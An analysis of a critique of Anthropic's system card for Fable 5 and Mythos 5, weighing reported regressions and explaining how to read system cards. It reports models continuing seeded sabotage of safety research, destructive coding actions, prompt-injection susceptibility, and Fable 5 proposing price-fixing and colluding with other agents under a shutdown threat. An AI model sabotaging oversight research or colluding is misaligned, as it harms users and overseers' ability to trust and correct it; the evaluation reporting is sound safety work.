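Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers did not test the models. They identified three regressions. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, and it was worse at resisting prompt injection and handling self-harm. They said Anthropic had disclosed these regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

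The card contains improvements as well as regressions, and their size depends on the older model used for comparison:

| Result | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Good news if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued sabotage already under way | 14% | 2% | 1% | Lower |
| Partly refused to help with safety research | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.5% | Lower |
| Told simulated data from real use when asked | 84% | 72% | 78% | Lower |
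| Responded appropriately throughout conversations about suicide and self-harm | 54% | 70% | 61% | Higher |
| Responded appropriately throughout conversations about child safety | 89% | 85% | 89% | Higher |

#### Sabotage of safety research

The figure of seven times comes from the first row, which compares 14% with 2%. In this test, AISI gave the model a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research, then checked whether it continued. When AISI gave Mythos 5 an ordinary research task instead, the model never sabotaged it. Simula's summary doesn't mention that record, so a reader could easily think that Mythos 5 sabotages research on its own initiative.

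The ratio is also imprecise. Anthropic published AISI's percentages as whole numbers, without confidence intervals or the number of runs. With rounding alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to nearly 10. Against Opus 4.8, the published figures give a ratio of 14 instead of 7.

Still, AISI called the increase noteworthy, and Anthropic's automated audit supports it, finding that Mythos 5 was more easily influenced than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8 by bad behaviour inserted into its earlier replies. AISI also warned that a model could start misbehaving for some other reason, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted, and then continue.

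Something like this may have happened in AISI's July incident, in which sustained activity by a single Mythos 5 agent accounted for most of the forbidden actions. Souly and colleagues say that summaries of earlier work contributed to the incident. Agents on long tasks regularly continue from such summaries, so the sabotage test may be less artificial than it looks.

#### Prompt injection

Anthropic's summary only partly supports Simula's claim about prompt injection, because it shows mixed results rather than a general decline. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on attacks against agents. Its scores on coding and computer-use tests fell between those of the two older models, and it had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan.

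#### Self-harm

Mythos 5 did 16 percentage points worse than Mythos Preview in conversations about self-harm. That decline looks large, but the test was small. The margins of error are 14 points for Mythos 5 and 13 for Mythos Preview, which implies about 50 conversations for each model. If the two samples were independent, the interval for the difference would run from a 3-point improvement to a 35-point decline. On single questions about suicide and self-harm, the two models did almost equally well.

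Anthropic nevertheless called the result a regression, partly because its experts read the conversations and found that Mythos 5 more often suggested clinically disputed substitutes for self-harm and more often gave users a diagnosis they had not mentioned. The model was better at responding to hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would change, but the experts judged it slightly weaker overall than both older models.

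With the revised instructions on claude.ai, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of the conversations, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8 there. Anthropic wrote the new instructions to address the faults its experts had found, so 96% may overstate how well the model handles other conversations. The instructions did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as a way to cope.

#### Whether the headline was too reassuring

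Anthropic's executive summary mentions the regressions on self-harm, but first says that the models perform similarly to earlier ones in this area. It does not mention AISI's finding on sabotage. It describes Mythos 5's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly behind Mythos Preview's and ahead of that of all other earlier Claude models.

Anthropic based its reading on much broader evidence than one sabotage test. Its audit involved about 2,900 investigations per model, and Mythos 5 scored close to the two older models on most measures. But a sharp rise in one situation can be lost in an average over many, and the summary should have included a sevenfold rise reported by an independent tester. Simula's criticism is therefore fair for sabotage, weaker for self-harm and doubtful for prompt injection.

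Simula also reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, though its summary doesn't identify them. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors' models.

Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without users' knowledge. Outside reviewers could also unknowingly test a weakened model. Simula was apparently referring to a restriction on help with developing rival AI models. Anthropic changed that safeguard within two days of the release, so that an Opus model answers instead and users of Anthropic's apps receive a notice.

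### How to read a system card for regressions

The result of a comparison depends on which older model the developer used, so that is worth checking first. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to Opus 4.8's, but according to the system card, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was the right comparison for most of the public, who had never had access to Mythos Preview. The approved organisations moving from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 needed the comparison between those two models.

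The choice of which earlier model to compare against can also hide a regression from the public. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to take destructive actions during coding, but more likely than Opus 4.8. It had all three models continue past sessions in which a Claude model had done damage. Because models tend to repeat their own mistakes, Anthropic used sessions from several versions and averaged the results. The differences were statistically significant, and Anthropic called the result an apparent regression. A reader who saw only the comparison with Mythos Preview could have missed most of the regression.

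Dropped tests are harder to notice, because a reader has to compare the new card with the old one. OpenAI named the two saturated prompt-injection tests it dropped for Astra. A reader can check whether a dropped test was saturated by looking up the last published scores. Little is lost by dropping a test if those scores were close to 100%, but the developer should explain further if they were around 85%. Astra scored 99.99% on a related test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, so OpenAI would have good reason to drop that test next.

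When a developer publishes confidence intervals, readers can check whether it treats gains and losses alike. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5's four-point gain over Mythos Preview on child safety was within the margin of error, but it called the 16-point loss on self-harm a regression even though those margins also overlapped. This inconsistency is reasonable because it leans towards reporting harm. A developer that dismissed losses as noise while advertising gains of the same size would deserve more suspicion. When a developer doesn't publish intervals, readers can often estimate them from the number of runs.

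The summary and the body may also give different impressions, so a reader with little time should read the outside testers' sections right after the summary. In Astra's card, that section describes AISI's attacks and Apollo's warning about its own results, neither of which appears in the summary. The summary reports the fall in severe flags in simulated coding work, but the rise in flags for credential searches appears only in the body.

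Andon Labs, one of the outside testers in the Mythos 5 card, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against other models and told the models that it would shut down the less profitable ones. Andon reported a partial regression from Opus 4.8 because only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, sometimes after describing this as unethical and illegal. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many messages as Opus 4.8 did, but it colluded more than twice as often even after Andon adjusted for this.

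Finally, a reader should look for anything the testers published after the release. AISI's rate for Astra was more than twice as high in the full study as in the system card, and only the study included Sol.
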